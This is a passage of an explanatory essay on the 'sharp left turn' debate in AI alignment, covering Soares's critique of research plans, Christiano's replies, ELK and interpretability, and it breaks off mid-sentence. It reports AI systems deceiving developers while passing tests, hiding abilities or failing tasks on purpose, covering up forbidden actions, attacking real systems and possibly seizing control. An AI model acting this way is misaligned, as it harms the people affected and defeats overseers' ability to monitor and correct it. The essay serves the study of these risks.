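One participant in the discussion of Soares's July post pointed out that learning between training updates would explain why corrections might come too late, but not why what the system learns should turn it against people. The participant suggested that the real causes might be the familiar ones, a wrong inner goal and the usefulness of power. That seems right. The new source of ability makes a wrong goal harder to repair, but MIRI still needs its earlier argument that the goal was probably wrong. Another participant added that learning outside training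 had become much easier to imagine, since a language model can save knowledge, strategies and code to a database and use them later.

A later review comment under Soares's post complains that many readers treat the turn as just an observation that capabilities generalize better, and miss the proposed mechanism behind it. The reviewer describes a network that starts as a loose collection of habits that together roughly serve some goal. A single coherent planner would score higher in training, so training moves the network toward one. But the planner need not have the goal that the old habits served, because a planner with different goals would score just as well. The developers' evidence of good behavior would then be about the old collection of habits, which the planner has replaced.

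This would explain why alignment fails just as capabilities generalize. But it depends on the planner replacing the habits rather than growing out of them and inheriting their aims. The reviewer gives no evidence for that, and admits to not having worked on the problem or understanding it well.

### Christiano and Shah on the odds

Christiano disputes the jump in capabilities in disagreement 10 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He says the arguments behind Yudkowsky's strong expectation of sharp gains don't make sense to him, and that Yudkowsky uses the comparison with primate evolution poorly. He calls the position "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", and finds the more detailed claims about hard thresholds much less plausible than those about overall speed. He writes in disagreement 4 that he expects AI systems to do research much as people do and to get gradually better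 at it, so he sees no crucial moment at which an AI becomes smart enough to improve itself.

Christiano rejects sharp gains but still expects fast progress. He thinks the world could go from AI with a large impact to an unrecognizable transformation within years, with a real chance of months, and that people outside the field wildly overestimate how long this will take. He also thinks an AI takeover might look like an abrupt coup. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether there will be usable systems at each level of capability along the way. If there are, a few months per level might or might not be enough time to learn from them.

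Soares's July post includes an imaginary opponent based partly on Shah, who replied in a long comment. He broke the idea into two claims. The first is that capabilities have roughly one natural structure, so nearly any AGI will have it unless its builders understand intelligence deeply. The second is that a system will therefore go, at some point, from having everything muddled together to having clean capabilities and muddled alignment. Shah accepted that his own plans would not help much in that case unless they succeeded wildly. He said he didn't work on the problem because he thought it was unlikely, not because it looked hopeless. He wanted to know whether he was wrong, but had found it hard to understand why Soares and Yudkowsky were so confident.

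Shah also says his answer would change under a weaker version of the claim, in which capabilities can have many structures and the dangerous one is only what developers get by default. Close supervision of a system's results and reasoning might then steer training toward a safer structure, and Shah's plans would matter again. A great deal therefore depends on whether capabilities can have only one structure. Soares's comparison with arithmetic supports a common set of rules for accurate thinking, but it does not show that every capable system must pursue goals in the same way.

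### Would gradual progress remove the problem?

One commenter on Soares's first post, who shared Christiano's hope that developers could keep training a system as it improved, asked how much of Soares's pessimism depended on the turn. The commenter asked how much safer humanity would be if people could scale systems as slowly as Soares liked, slowing down whenever improvement began to accelerate.

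The commenter also saw two reasons why slow progress might not be enough. Past some level of capability, people can't tell whether a system's output is good, so they can't correct it properly however much time they have. And, as in item 6, a careful developer's slow pace doesn't stop a careless one from moving faster.

The first of these is more serious for alignment research, because even perfect coordination would not remove it. In the weekly company, the staff may have a whole year at each level and still approve a plan whose flaw none of them can see. Gradual progress removes item 15's problem of many simultaneous failures and gives developers time to look for better ways of checking, but they still have to find them. Another commenter thought the sharpness was a major crux for a different reason. Some plans need help with the research from an AI that is slightly smarter than people but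 not yet dangerous, and a jump would take developers past that stage before they could use such an AI.

### Could developers see a jump coming?

In September 2022, Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda argued in the post "We may be able to see sharp left turns coming" that abilities that appear suddenly may have gradual causes. Researchers had reported that language models acquire some skills abruptly at a certain size. Perez and Nanda pointed to seven tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, on which scores turned sharply upward as models grew. The probability the models gave to the correct answer on these tasks had already been rising smoothly.

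One reason this can happen is that many tests require several things to go right in a row. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a single mistake ruins it:

chance of finishing the task = (chance of getting one step right)^20

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of finishing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A developer who counts only finished tasks sees almost no progress and then a surge, while one who measures single steps sees steady improvement. But the surge still has real effects. If the 20 steps make up a break-in, the number of successful break-ins rises abruptly even if the underlying skill improves smoothly. Measuring single steps gives warning only to people who know which steps to measure.

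Perez and Nanda hoped to use the method on deception and power-seeking, and to test remedies while models were still too weak to do harm. One commenter asked which point on a smooth line was supposed to signal the jump, and objected that the post showed smooth lines only for tasks that did jump. If the lines for tasks that never improved looked the same, they would not help predict jumps. Another noted that, in a related experiment, the probabilities models gave to right and wrong answers at first rose together, and separated only in models trained with somewhat more than 10^22 arithmetic operations. A growing probability of threatening statements might therefore mean only that a model is getting better at producing sentences.

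A defender of the post replied that smooth lines were still good evidence of gradual change inside the models. The commenter expected that someone who saw only the small models' results could predict the large models' scores, and hoped somebody would test this. Perez and Nanda then clarified that they thought researchers could foresee whether a dangerous behavior would appear, but not exactly when. Nanda added that he still expected abrupt internal changes to be important.

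Another commenter imagined measuring how likely a chimpanzee is to invent algebra. The estimate would be practically zero, even though humans, a close relative, did invent it. This objection is strongest if the turn is a new source of ability, since tests of a model's current abilities don't measure what it could teach itself over several months. Several readers doubted that Perez and Nanda were discussing Soares's turn at all. Still, Perez and Nanda's evidence weakens the case for an unforeseeable jump, at least on tasks that people already know how to score.

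### Can anything count against the claim?

Soares himself raises the objection that his claim is unfalsifiable. He had already said that he would learn little from good answers to moral questions, and he expects systems to improve on various measures of alignment before the turn, creating a false sense of security. He says he is stating this in advance so that he can point back to it when people ask him to change his mind.

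He names three things that could change his mind. One is a technical understanding of intelligence that undermined his model. Another is AI passing certain capability thresholds without a turn, though he can't specify the thresholds and only hopes to recognize them when he sees them. The third is full superintelligence without a turn, which would convince him, but too late to affect what he works on. He admits that people who are skeptical now are likely to stay skeptical until it is too late, because he thinks most of the advance evidence is already in.

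The claim is therefore testable in principle but very hard to test in time. Its main weakness is that it doesn't specify how general a system must be before the turn happens, so whenever a stronger system behaves well, a defender can say that it isn't general enough yet. Christiano similarly complains that Yudkowsky's predictions tend to take effect only at some later point, which makes his record impossible to assess. Christiano offered to make competing predictions on any question Yudkowsky chose.

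Probability theory puts a limit on how far anyone can discount good news:

chance of a turn before the test = (chance of bad behavior × chance of a turn if it occurs) + (chance of good behavior × chance of a turn if it occurs)

Suppose someone thinks a sharp left turn is 50% likely, expects bad behavior in a test half the time, and would raise that estimate to 60% after seeing it. Good behavior must then lower the estimate to 40%, so that the two possible estimates average to 50%. Soares can consistently ignore good answers to moral questions, provided he would have ignored bad ones as well. The same rule applies to Anthropic's 2026 reruns of its cybersecurity tests. Anyone who would have counted it in MIRI's favor if the most capable model had behaved worst must treat its not doing so as slight evidence against MIRI.

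A stronger test would freeze a system's training, let it learn from its own notes and experiments for months, and compare its conduct before and after. If it became much more capable and still accepted correction, that would bear directly on Soares's claim that such gains bring no alignment with them. A failure would also be informative, and would do far less harm in a weak system. Adam Jermyn argues in *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens* (2022) that researchers can study these turns if they first occur in weak models, and he suggests putting weak models in environments that encourage alignment failures. If the first turn happens near human level, researchers lose the chance to study deception by experiment and to use powerful AI research tools beforehand. One reader replied that people could probably contain a human-level system in a well-built simulation and study it there,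 but another doubted this.

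## Which research plans did Soares say missed the problem, and how did their authors answer?

In July 2022, a month after naming the sharp left turn, Soares reviewed about a dozen research proposals and asked whether each would help keep a system aligned through the turn. A proposal passed if achieving everything its author hoped for, however unlikely, would solve a real part of that problem.

Soares counted at least nine plans that either assumed the problem away or tried to get around it, and about two that might add a little safety if somebody else solved it. He counted four or five that worked on some part of it, and MIRI was supporting three of those.

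Soares wrote nearly all of the post as short dialogues between himself and other researchers, and he invented the other side's lines. He warned that he was probably misunderstanding the proposals and making some of them sound stupider than they were. He had shown a few dialogues to the people in them, but stopped because it slowed him down too much. Only the exchange with Stuart Armstrong is real. Soares could not work out Armstrong's position from published writing, and Armstrong and a colleague, Rebecca Gorman, asked him to use their own words. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) was Christiano's project, but Ryan Greenblatt speaks for it in the post, only because Christiano was on vacation when Soares last tried to understand it. Soares also wrote that everyone he criticized deserved praise for trying, and that he had worked on the problem himself for a few years and failed.

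One LessWrong reader later commented under Soares's post that it was embarrassing to criticize imaginary paraphrases when a critic can quote what people actually published. Another replied that checking every description would have been too much work for such a broad survey, and that the people described could object in the comments. Several did, and nearly all of them corrected something in Soares's descriptions.

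### The plans and his objections

| Plan, and the person Soares attached to it | Idea | Soares's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful AI (Owen Cotton-Barratt) | Train systems to be truthful, then ask them whether they are plotting anything | Nobody knows how to put truthfulness into a system or keep it there through the turn |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (Ryan Greenblatt, for Christiano) | Train a second system to report what the first one knows | The first system may gain abilities and concepts that the second can't follow |
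| AI services (Eric Drexler) | Divide the work among narrow systems, none of which pursues large goals of its own | Either the narrow systems are too weak to matter, or one of them contains the whole problem |
| Training regimes (Evan Hubinger) | Find a way of training that makes systems both capable and aligned, then give it to everyone | This takes a solution for granted and adds two further requirements |
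| Careful training (a "straw" Ngo or Shah) | Train while watching for wrong inner goals, and hope for the best | This gives no reason why alignment would carry over when capabilities do |
| The true objective (Vivek Hebbar) | Score a system on exactly what people value, so that every correction teaches skill and values together | Much of the skill will come from sources other than training |
| Concept extrapolation (Stuart Armstrong) | Teach systems to extend human concepts sensibly to new situations | Work on image classifiers sheds little light on how to aim a powerful system |
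| Political cooperation (Andrew Critch) | Get companies or governments to slow down and take care | They won't agree, and would still need a technical solution if they did |

Soares also discusses the hope that modest aims, such as deferring to operators and having little impact, would be easier to give an AI. He agrees that such aims are simpler to describe than human values as a whole, but replies that developers would still have to find out how to give an AI the aims they choose. His main objection to using genetic engineering to produce more intelligent people is that there probably isn't time.

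Soares objects less to Drexler and Critch than to most of the others, because they know they are trying to get around the problem. He complains that the field consisted almost entirely of such contingency plans, and compares it to a pandemic preparedness field that spends most of its effort getting people to eat healthier food to strengthen their immune systems.

Soares thought the chance of an agreement among the leading companies had passed by late 2015. He told anyone who hoped for global coordination to practice on pandemic preparedness, since the world had just had a warning there. He added that even a successful alliance would need leaders who can tell a good plan from a bad one. A later commenter thought events since the post supported Critch over Soares, but still expected the political strategy to fail more often than not.

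One commenter defended Drexler, and thought Soares's description bore little resemblance to his proposal. The commenter asked readers to imagine three plotters who can talk only over Slack, the office messaging service. Their plot is much easier to discover because anyone can read the messages, and a system built from separate modules would be easier to watch for the same reason. This partly answers Soares's dilemma, because the modules don't need to be weak as long as dangerous plans have to pass through a channel people can read. The argument fails if the modules find another channel, or if their messages no longer mean what they appear to mean.

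### Truthfulness and diamonds

To show why truthfulness is hard to instill, Soares uses a task he considers easier than the two strawberries. An AI must turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The task requires no corrigibility, because the AI never has to stop, and diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice. Yet he says nobody has any real idea how to build such a system. Developers could train an AI to make diamond-like objects in many settings, but he expects it to do something else after the turn. Truth is a much harder target, since it depends on what the operators believe and on which translations of an AI's unfamiliar concepts into human words would count as manipulation.

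One commenter tried to design the diamond-maker. The plan was to train it in many real and simulated environments, some with different subatomic physics, and reward it for telling diamond from close imitations, so that its idea of diamond would still hold after any discovery about what matter is made of. Another commenter answered that every step of the form "train it by X so it learns Y" assumes alignment. A system with a different goal could pass all the tests and wait until training was over.

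A third reader expected no trouble, because a system that learned deeper physics would still find diamond a natural concept, just as people kept the concept of an apple after discovering quantum mechanics. That is plausible, but it doesn't answer Soares's doubt about whether a system that kept the concept would also keep pursuing diamond.

Cotton-Barratt replied that truthful AI was never an attempt at the hard part of alignment. He thought institutions that demand truthfulness from AI might leave society better placed to handle hard problems, and that the subject might attract talented people who would otherwise work on something unrelated. He said Soares could berate him for choosing not to work on the hard part, but not for missing the point. He couldn't yet see the hard part clearly, and feared that a direct attack would produce work he would later think beside the point, so he preferred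 to build up knowledge around it and check back from time to time. The alignment appendix to the Truthful AI paper says much the same, its main author added, since it warns that work on truthfulness will run into many of the difficulties alignment researchers already know about.

So Soares's objection works against the plan in his dialogue, but that plan was not Cotton-Barratt's. The appendix's author thought Soares had made a similar mistake about Hubinger, whose remark seemed to be about getting people to adopt a solution once somebody has one.

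### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong's project began with the difficulty in the used-car dealer example, that a system may learn a crude stand-in for the real goal. Armstrong wanted the system to revise its goal whenever its picture of the world became more detailed, so that its alignment would change whenever its capabilities grew.

His group's benchmark uses pictures of faces with words written on them. In the labeled pictures, the word always matches the expression, so the labels could refer to either the face or the writing. The unlabeled pictures include mismatches, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written across it. A good algorithm should detect that either feature could explain the labels and keep both as candidates.

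Soares took from this mainly that the system would ask for help with ambiguous pictures, which he called one of many shallow ideas worth using. Bensinger, who joined the exchange, thought that making an image classifier cautious and making an AGI safe were as different as building a safe bridge and a safe elevator. Armstrong replied that asking people was a minor part of the method and that he had repeatedly tried to play it down. The main task, he said, was to generate possible extensions of the training goal. There were several ways to choose among them, but all would fail if humanity could not survive any of the candidates. He thought almost nobody had done useful work on generating them. He called his own results simplistic but probably the best in the world, which he found depressing.

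The method addresses part of MIRI's argument more directly than Soares allowed. MIRI says training does not determine which goal a system learns, and an algorithm that can list the goals consistent with its training would show developers which ones remain possible. But a classifier only outputs labels, so choosing the right candidate determines its behavior. A system that plans has further motives, and Armstrong's experiments had not addressed how the chosen candidate would come to govern those motives.

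### Eliciting latent knowledge

Suppose a water company trains an AI to predict its dam's instrument readings. After enough training, the AI may be able to tell from faint patterns in the readings that water is getting under the foundation, even while the engineers' screens look normal. The company would like to ask the AI whether the foundation is sound.

ELK is the problem of getting an honest answer from an AI. Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed to train a "reporter", an addition to the AI that reads its internal activity and answers questions in plain language. The company can score the reporter on questions that its engineers can check, for instance by digging. But on those questions, a reporter that translates the information in the AI's internal activity would do no better than one that works out what the engineers would conclude and tells them that. The two would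 differ only on questions the engineers can't check, which are the ones the company needs the reporter for. ARC was looking for a training method that reliably produces the first kind. It had considered simple rules, such as favoring reporters that need little computation, but doubted that these would be enough.

In Soares's version of the plan, the company keeps training the reporter alongside the AI and adds a third system that uses the reporter's answers to find bad behavior, so that training can remove it early. The plan assumes that if a training process can create a way of thinking, a similar process can learn to decode it.

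Soares raises two objections. If many of the AI's gains come from outside training, as he expects, exposing bad behavior to gradient descent might not remove it, at least not quickly. The AI may also develop concepts that the reporter can't interpret. He imagines somebody who scans mammal brains throughout their evolution and decodes the visual cortex well all the way up to primates. Then one species invents language and starts thinking about topology, and the tools that worked on vision are of little use.

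He adds that a reporter able to keep up would be decoding an alien mind, which probably takes great ability. The reporter would then have to go through the sharp left turn too, and developers would need a way to keep it honest as it did, which is the problem of truthful AI again.

An ARC researcher corrected the description in the comments. ARC did not expect to ask an AI whether it was deceiving anyone, because the AI might not know. ARC wanted answers to a narrow set of questions, enough to judge how good the results of an action would be. The researcher regarded ELK as one part of giving a system the right score, and the sharp left turn as mainly a problem about the system's inner goals. Christiano thought the turn still mattered for ELK, since it might stop the reporter from generalizing from questions people can answer to questions they can't.

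### Christiano's reply on ELK

Christiano answered the first objection at length. He had already thought about abilities that come from sources other than gradient descent, and he listed four.

| Where new ability might come from | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|
| The AI runs a search of its own, for theories that fit the data or for policies that work | This resembles aligning gradient descent itself, but training must now reward an aligned inner search, and that search must be nearly as easy to learn as an unaligned one |
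| Patterns of thought inside the AI compete, and those that gain influence take over | This is harder, because nobody directs the competition; developers might have to run a deliberate search that outperforms it |
| The AI works out how to think better | An aligned AI will try to improve in ways that keep it aligned |
| The AI invents new algorithms that carry their own risks | An aligned AI will see the danger and work on it, as future people would |

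He considered some of these real problems, but none of them fatal to ARC's approach. On the competition inside the AI, he even suggested that a large enough network might be dangerous before any training, because some patterns of activity win out over others.

Christiano's answers on self-improvement and new algorithms depend on the AI already being aligned when its capabilities grow. He compares this growth with human culture, arguing that if people had really cared about the amount of human DNA in the universe, they would have used their growing knowledge to increase it. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks new knowledge erodes goals by itself. Instrumental convergence supports it, because a system with good goals has the same reason to protect them as a system with bad ones. But the reply does not help if the AI only appeared to be aligned, as OpenMind's did. Christiano also admits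 that an AI might want to stay aligned and fail, much as people who want humanity to flourish may build machines that want something else.

He found Soares's other objection too vague to answer. It seemed to him to mean either that ELK might be unsolvable or that abilities might arise outside gradient descent, a point he had just addressed. He also rejected the picture of the reporter as a separate mind trying to decode an alien one. ARC thinks about a single step of training. If developers have a good reporter before the step, they need only find a good one after it, when the AI has changed very slightly, so the reporter never has to decode an unfamiliar mind all at once.

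In that comparison, the interpreter is in trouble if the language can gain ten thousand words between one lesson and the next, and Soares expects gains of that kind. Christiano answered that nobody had described the thinking that would produce them. ARC tries to describe specific ways a system might generalize far outside its training, such as following longer chains of valid deduction or learning by trial and error in a new setting, and then looks for one that would defeat a proposed reporter.

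He anticipated the reply that people understand all these kinds of thinking, while a real AI's would be alien. He argued that ARC can allow for this by supposing that people had never discovered some known fact about good reasoning, then asking whether the alignment method would still work. Most of ARC's approaches to ELK don't depend on a person being able to explain why the AI's thinking succeeds.

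ELK was unsolved, so none of this shows that the plan works. Christiano granted that Soares could reasonably find ARC's hopes too vague to engage with, since he found Soares's arguments too vague to engage with as well. But the exchange weakens the claim that ELK assumes all ability comes from gradient descent, because ARC had considered the other sources of ability and had at least a provisional answer to each.

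### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's natural abstractions hypothesis is that the world itself determines which summaries of it are useful, so very different minds should arrive at many of the same concepts. For example, to predict how a car will handle, an engineer can ignore almost everything about the air molecules in a tire except the pressure. An engineer from another planet would need the same number, because the other details make no difference to anything farther away. If he is right, a theory of these summaries could help people read an AI's concepts.

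Soares counted Wentworth's theory as a real attempt on the problem. He expects an AI's internal picture of the world to change drastically at the turn. A developer who had found the part of the network that represented tire pressure might lose track of it once the AI began to think about individual molecules. If Wentworth is right, something in the new picture must still represent tire pressure, and the theory would help the developer find it. Soares calls this the first step toward directing an AI's motives at a particular concept.

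Bensinger, reading a draft, asked why Drexler's idea of a special language for narrow AI systems didn't deserve the same credit. Soares answered that Drexler wanted a language rich enough for the systems to help people but too limited to make them dangerous, so that people could end the period of danger without using an AI that had taken the turn. Wentworth, by contrast, wanted to understand an AI that had already taken it.

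Soares doubted that the hypothesis was true in the way the plan needs. He thought the plan was very unlikely to succeed, and somewhat less likely than interpretability, which he also thought very unlikely. One commenter was even more pessimistic, arguing that knowing a mind has a concept of pressure does not show how the mind stores it, and that there may be many equally natural ways to store it.

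Soares's fictional version of Wentworth admits that he has mostly left this work to develop an account of human values. The real Wentworth replied that he had discussed that account once with Yudkowsky and had never spent much time on it. Most of his effort was going into how minds represent abstractions and how those representations match structures in the world. He wanted claims that researchers could test on many existing systems, and theorems that would extend those claims to new kinds of systems. He said this looked like a much more ambitious version of interpretability.

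Success would still leave a good deal to do. In the used-car example, a developer who could find both "the car's real condition" and "what the mechanic will find" inside the AI would then have to make it base its reports on the first.

Soares gave similar credit to a few theorists whom MIRI supported, including Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, for working on confusions about how minds can have aims. He expected such work to take about a century at the pace of the previous decade. A commenter on the EA Forum complained that he had left out another kind of theory. The commenter had proved that an agent of a certain design won't try to kill everyone if its designers set one parameter high enough. The proof assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent can consider, and the design needs far too much computation to run. The commenter thought that the underlying idea was sound and that these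 were problems for computer scientists.

### Interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Soares gives Nanda, who worked on it, a single line, asking what would happen if there were a lot of it. Soares wanted more of it himself, but thought it would solve the hard problem only under three conditions:

- The tools keep working on fairly difficult concepts in an AGI that has already taken the turn.
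- The AGI happens to have a design that lets people aim it at a concept of their choosing.
- The tools give people so deep an understanding of this alien mind that they can use it to do the aiming.

He was skeptical about all three. He expected interpretability to serve as a "force-multiplier" for some other plan, and thought researchers were aiming at much easier targets. He also suspected that the work would improve capabilities long before it was good enough for alignment.

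One reader asked whether Soares thought it useless to study simpler systems, since people who want to understand the human brain spend much of their time on animal brains. A commenter who knew his views replied that Soares would value a complete understanding of GPT-3, but that nobody was close to one. The commenter added that the first human-level system would pose a new problem, with much less time to solve it because other developers would soon have such systems too.

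Wentworth said an ambitious program would need tools that keep working when developers change how they build networks or when a network changes how it represents the world. The tools would also have to connect the structures they find to things people understand, such as a search for plans, and guarantee that no dangerous thinking happens elsewhere in the network. Wentworth added that understanding the parts is not enough. Each artificial neuron is very simple, so if it were enough, researchers would have understood neural networks long ago.

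Two of the best-known interpretability teams have since turned away from the ambitious target. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to solving specific safety problems and measuring their progress by experiment. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said that one influence was Anthropic's work on whether a model can tell it is being tested.

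Anthropic's own interpretability team followed a year later. Its main aim had been to explain networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Lindsey also gives more urgent reasons. Claude models had attacked real people's systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needed to find out why. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

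Anthropic has successfully trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text, which Soares would probably not have expected. It calls the method natural language autoencoders. Lindsey says tools of this sort are the basis of monitors the company already runs on its models, though they are not reliable enough to be the main defense.

Such a translator resembles ARC's reporter and is open to the same doubt. Its fluent account of what a model is thinking might be accurate or only sound plausible to a reader, and researchers can tell which only where they have another way to check.

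The field is still far from meeting the three conditions. The translation tools work on difficult concepts in strong models, which is progress toward the first condition, but nobody has tested them across a jump like the one Soares predicts. The 2026 work on monitors and investigations helps people notice bad aims but does much less to help them choose good ones. Soares's forecast that the field would play a supporting role has held up well so far. His scanner example has held up less well, because models' thoughts have become harder to read gradually, from one model to the next, and researchers have had time to adapt their methods.

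### Did the plans assume the problem away?

Soares says the ELK plan is "assuming its way clean out of reality", and he writes nearly the same of Hubinger's and Hebbar's plans. This criticism covers two different faults. Some plans include a step that nobody knows how to carry out, such as training a system to be truthful and having it stay truthful. That is a defect whether or not a sharp left turn happens. Other plans are designed for a world in which the turn doesn't happen, and those are mistaken only if the turn is likely.

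Shah thought a sharp left turn was unlikely and said he was working on the scenarios he did expect. Ngo put the chance that Soares was right at perhaps 20%. He objected to the line in the dialogue about not seeing why Soares was worried, because he was worried too, for the same reasons, but didn't see why Soares was so confident.

How much those probabilities matter is easy to see with invented numbers:

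gain in the chance of survival = (chance of a turn × gain if it comes) + (chance of no turn × gain if it doesn't)

Suppose a team could either do theoretical work that adds 1 percentage point to humanity's chance of survival only if the turn comes, or improve the supervision of AI systems, which adds 5 points only if it doesn't.

| Chance of a turn | Gain from theory | Gain from supervision |
|---|---|---|
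| 20% | 0.2 points | 4 points |
| 95% | 0.95 points | 0.25 points |

The two are equal when the chance is five in six. At Ngo's 20%, most teams should work on supervision, but Soares's test would wrongly classify them as missing the point because it doesn't count gains in the worlds he considers unrealistic.

His call to allocate research effort differently holds up better against this than his judgments of particular plans do. The first few people to work on a neglected problem probably achieve more than the hundredth person on a popular one, so even someone at 20% should want more people on the neglected problem. Ngo agreed that people should aim more directly at the worlds where alignment is hard, and Cotton-Barratt thought the field would be healthier if more of them did. Soares wrote that a hundred largely independent research programs of the right kind, with two hundred people across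 them, might persuade him that the odds were good, even if he didn't believe in any one of them.

### Did MIRI ever make the problem concrete?

Christiano replied that Soares had a strong intuition about which part was hard, but that the intuition had not yet had much contact with reality or formal reasoning. He said that talking about a "capabilities well" didn't help until somebody described it and explained why particular methods would fail there. Christiano had spent a lot of time around MIRI and suspected he understood its position better than almost anyone outside it, but he still couldn't tell what the argument was.

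Wentworth objected that this way of working assumes that stating the problem precisely is not the hard part. If it is, a researcher who works only on what is already clear may never reach the rest. Wentworth compared the approach to claiming that nobody has any idea whether an updated vaccine works until the last stage of trials ends. A plan that fixes only the failures people can describe will also tend to miss the ones they haven't thought of.

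Christiano replied that he had meant something less strict by "concrete". He wanted examples, not necessarily formal ones, of how the difficulty defeats particular methods. He compared his critics to someone who tells a cryptographer not to bother with a known way of intercepting messages because the real difficulty is that security is hard. He thought people who are good at security spend most of their time on specific attacks and generalize after seeing enough of them. Another commenter extended the analogy with an engineer building a quantum computer, since the worst attack may break an assumption the cryptographer never thought to question.

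Christiano has the stronger argument in the 2022 texts. Soares offers one mechanism, learning outside gradient descent, and explains it mostly by comparison with human culture. Christiano's four sources of ability are more specific than anything in the post he was answering, and he says which worries him most. Wentworth's point still limits what ARC's method can show. Finding a remedy for every failure people can describe is good evidence only if they can describe most of the failures that matter.

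Another reader suggested that the two sides were symmetric, with Christiano asking for concrete problems and Soares and Yudkowsky asking for concrete solutions. Christiano disagreed. He said that ARC was trying to write down actual algorithms, and that he spent much of his time looking for the best arguments that they would fail. He would have been persuaded by an alignment method that passed every concrete test and then failed for the reason Soares gave, but he knew of none, partly because the existing methods all failed in simpler ways first.

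## Where did Paul Christiano agree and disagree?

Three weeks before Soares reviewed the research plans, Christiano published a general reply to Yudkowsky. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* lists 19 numbered agreements and 27 numbered disagreements, and ends with an assessment of how Yudkowsky argues. Christiano states most of the disagreements without defending them, so much of the argument is in the comments.

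Christiano had a doctorate in learning theory and had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI when Filan (2021) interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. He had also helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. By 2022 he was at ARC, where he focused on cases in which almost everything goes wrong.

### The 19 agreements

Christiano thinks powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He considers this much more likely than people destroying themselves with new physical technology. He thinks dangerous systems could exist soon, and he doesn't expect a strong consensus about the danger before they pose a serious risk each year. Even with a consensus, he thinks the world might respond badly. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would handle such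 a challenge well, and its response to COVID lowered his confidence.

Christiano agrees with much of MIRI's technical case. He thinks there is probably no reward, among those a computer can calculate and training can optimize, that people would be happy to have an arbitrarily smart system maximize. The hospital system scored on patients' charts, for instance, would have a reason to alter them once it was clever enough. He is most hopeful about methods in which the scoring improves as the system gets smarter.

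He also accepts that good behavior in training may be weak evidence of a system's motives, because a capable system with almost any goal could score well to protect its influence. He does not expect a system to learn to be nice in general by imitating nice behavior. He thinks it would more likely imitate whatever process produced the examples, including that process's mistakes.

Christiano adds that no current plan has a high chance of working without a lot of revision. Researchers in other fields usually pick problems just beyond their reach, but people chose alignment because it matters, and nobody has made sure that it can be solved. He explained in a comment that he began with the agreements partly so that readers wouldn't think he was saying everything was fine.

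### One try, but many lessons

The first disagreement is about what people can learn before an AI system could overpower them. Christiano accepts that they must get alignment right the first time a system could do so, but he thinks they can learn from earlier experiments and failures. Similarly, engineers may have only one attempt to land a probe on a distant planet, but they can test its parachute on Earth for years.

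In 2022, alignment researchers had small-scale models of alignment failures, interpretability standards they couldn't yet meet, and theoretical questions they couldn't yet answer, but nothing forced them to use these. A company can't easily sell an aircraft that crashes, but it can probably sell useful AI without solving alignment. Christiano therefore thinks that having only one try makes the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific problem only somewhat harder.

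One commenter objected that researchers have to learn from analogies, because they can't study an AI that would win a fight with humanity until they have built one. Another thought that even the best possible program of experiments would prevent only the embarrassing failures. The probe's engineers have the same problem, since they can't bring the planet's atmosphere into the laboratory. They manage because they know a lot about atmospheres, but nobody in 2022 knew as much about how trained goals generalize. Christiano denied that training must make one great leap in intelligence, and smaller steps would make each analogy closer.

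He also doubts that capable systems will hide what they can do while they wait for a chance to take over. Companies constantly train AI to do impressive things, and that training works against any system that holds back. People should therefore see systems that do something slightly less impressive than designing molecular machinery before they see one that can. In a December 2023 review of the post, Kosoy objects that a developer may train a system on tasks where data is plentiful and then use it on tasks where data is scarce. The system could deliberately fail at the data-scarce tasks, and training would have had little opportunity to punish that.

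### Will AI help before it can take over?

Christiano expects AI to become useful for alignment research before it is catastrophically dangerous. He thinks systems will propose ideas, find faults in them and suggest changes, in small ways at first. By the time they can double the pace of AI research, he expects they can also greatly speed up alignment research. He rejects the idea that an AI will improve itself extremely fast before it has done anything superhuman in other fields.

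Christiano grants that AI help with alignment research doesn't remove the problem. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people working alone need eight years to solve alignment and six to build a system that could overpower them. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of work, they need four years and three, and the dangerous system still arrives first. Alignment comes first only if AI's speedup of alignment research is more than a third larger than its speedup of the other work.

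Several critics expected the opposite. One said that people know how to direct AI at measurable goals, such as a new program's performance on a set of tasks, but know much less about directing it at alignment. Kosoy similarly argued that training data may be easier to produce for AI research because its objectives are easier to state exactly. These are good reasons to doubt Christiano's claim, but it is a stronger reply to the idea that self-improvement would leave people no time to use AI at all.

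In disagreement 22, Christiano argues that AI can transform the world while it remains worse than people in many respects, because it is fast and cheap. He originally added that such systems would make human work on alignment obsolete, but after a commenter questioned this, he agreed that it was wrong and marked the phrase as retracted. He still thought the systems might contribute a great deal, but expected people to have different strengths and so plenty left to do. The correction matters because a field that still depends on human researchers can't speed up without limit, however many copies of an AI it runs.

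### Is checking easier than producing?

An AI's contributions are useful only if people can tell good ones from bad. Yudkowsky argues that people couldn't check the plans a powerful system would propose. Christiano thinks this is probably wrong, because verifying work is much easier than producing it in practically every field of research and development.

A commenter asked for examples from different fields, and others supplied counterexamples. In many fields, most of the difficulty is knowing which questions to ask, and a checker needs that expertise as much as a producer does. Checkers can also miss subtle flaws. For eleven years, mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's flawed proof that four colors are enough for any map. The commenter who raised this case noted that subtle flaws are far more likely in work designed to deceive.

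The general claim can be true but not enough. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 alignment proposals, 10 of which would work, and reviewers approve 95% of the working ones.

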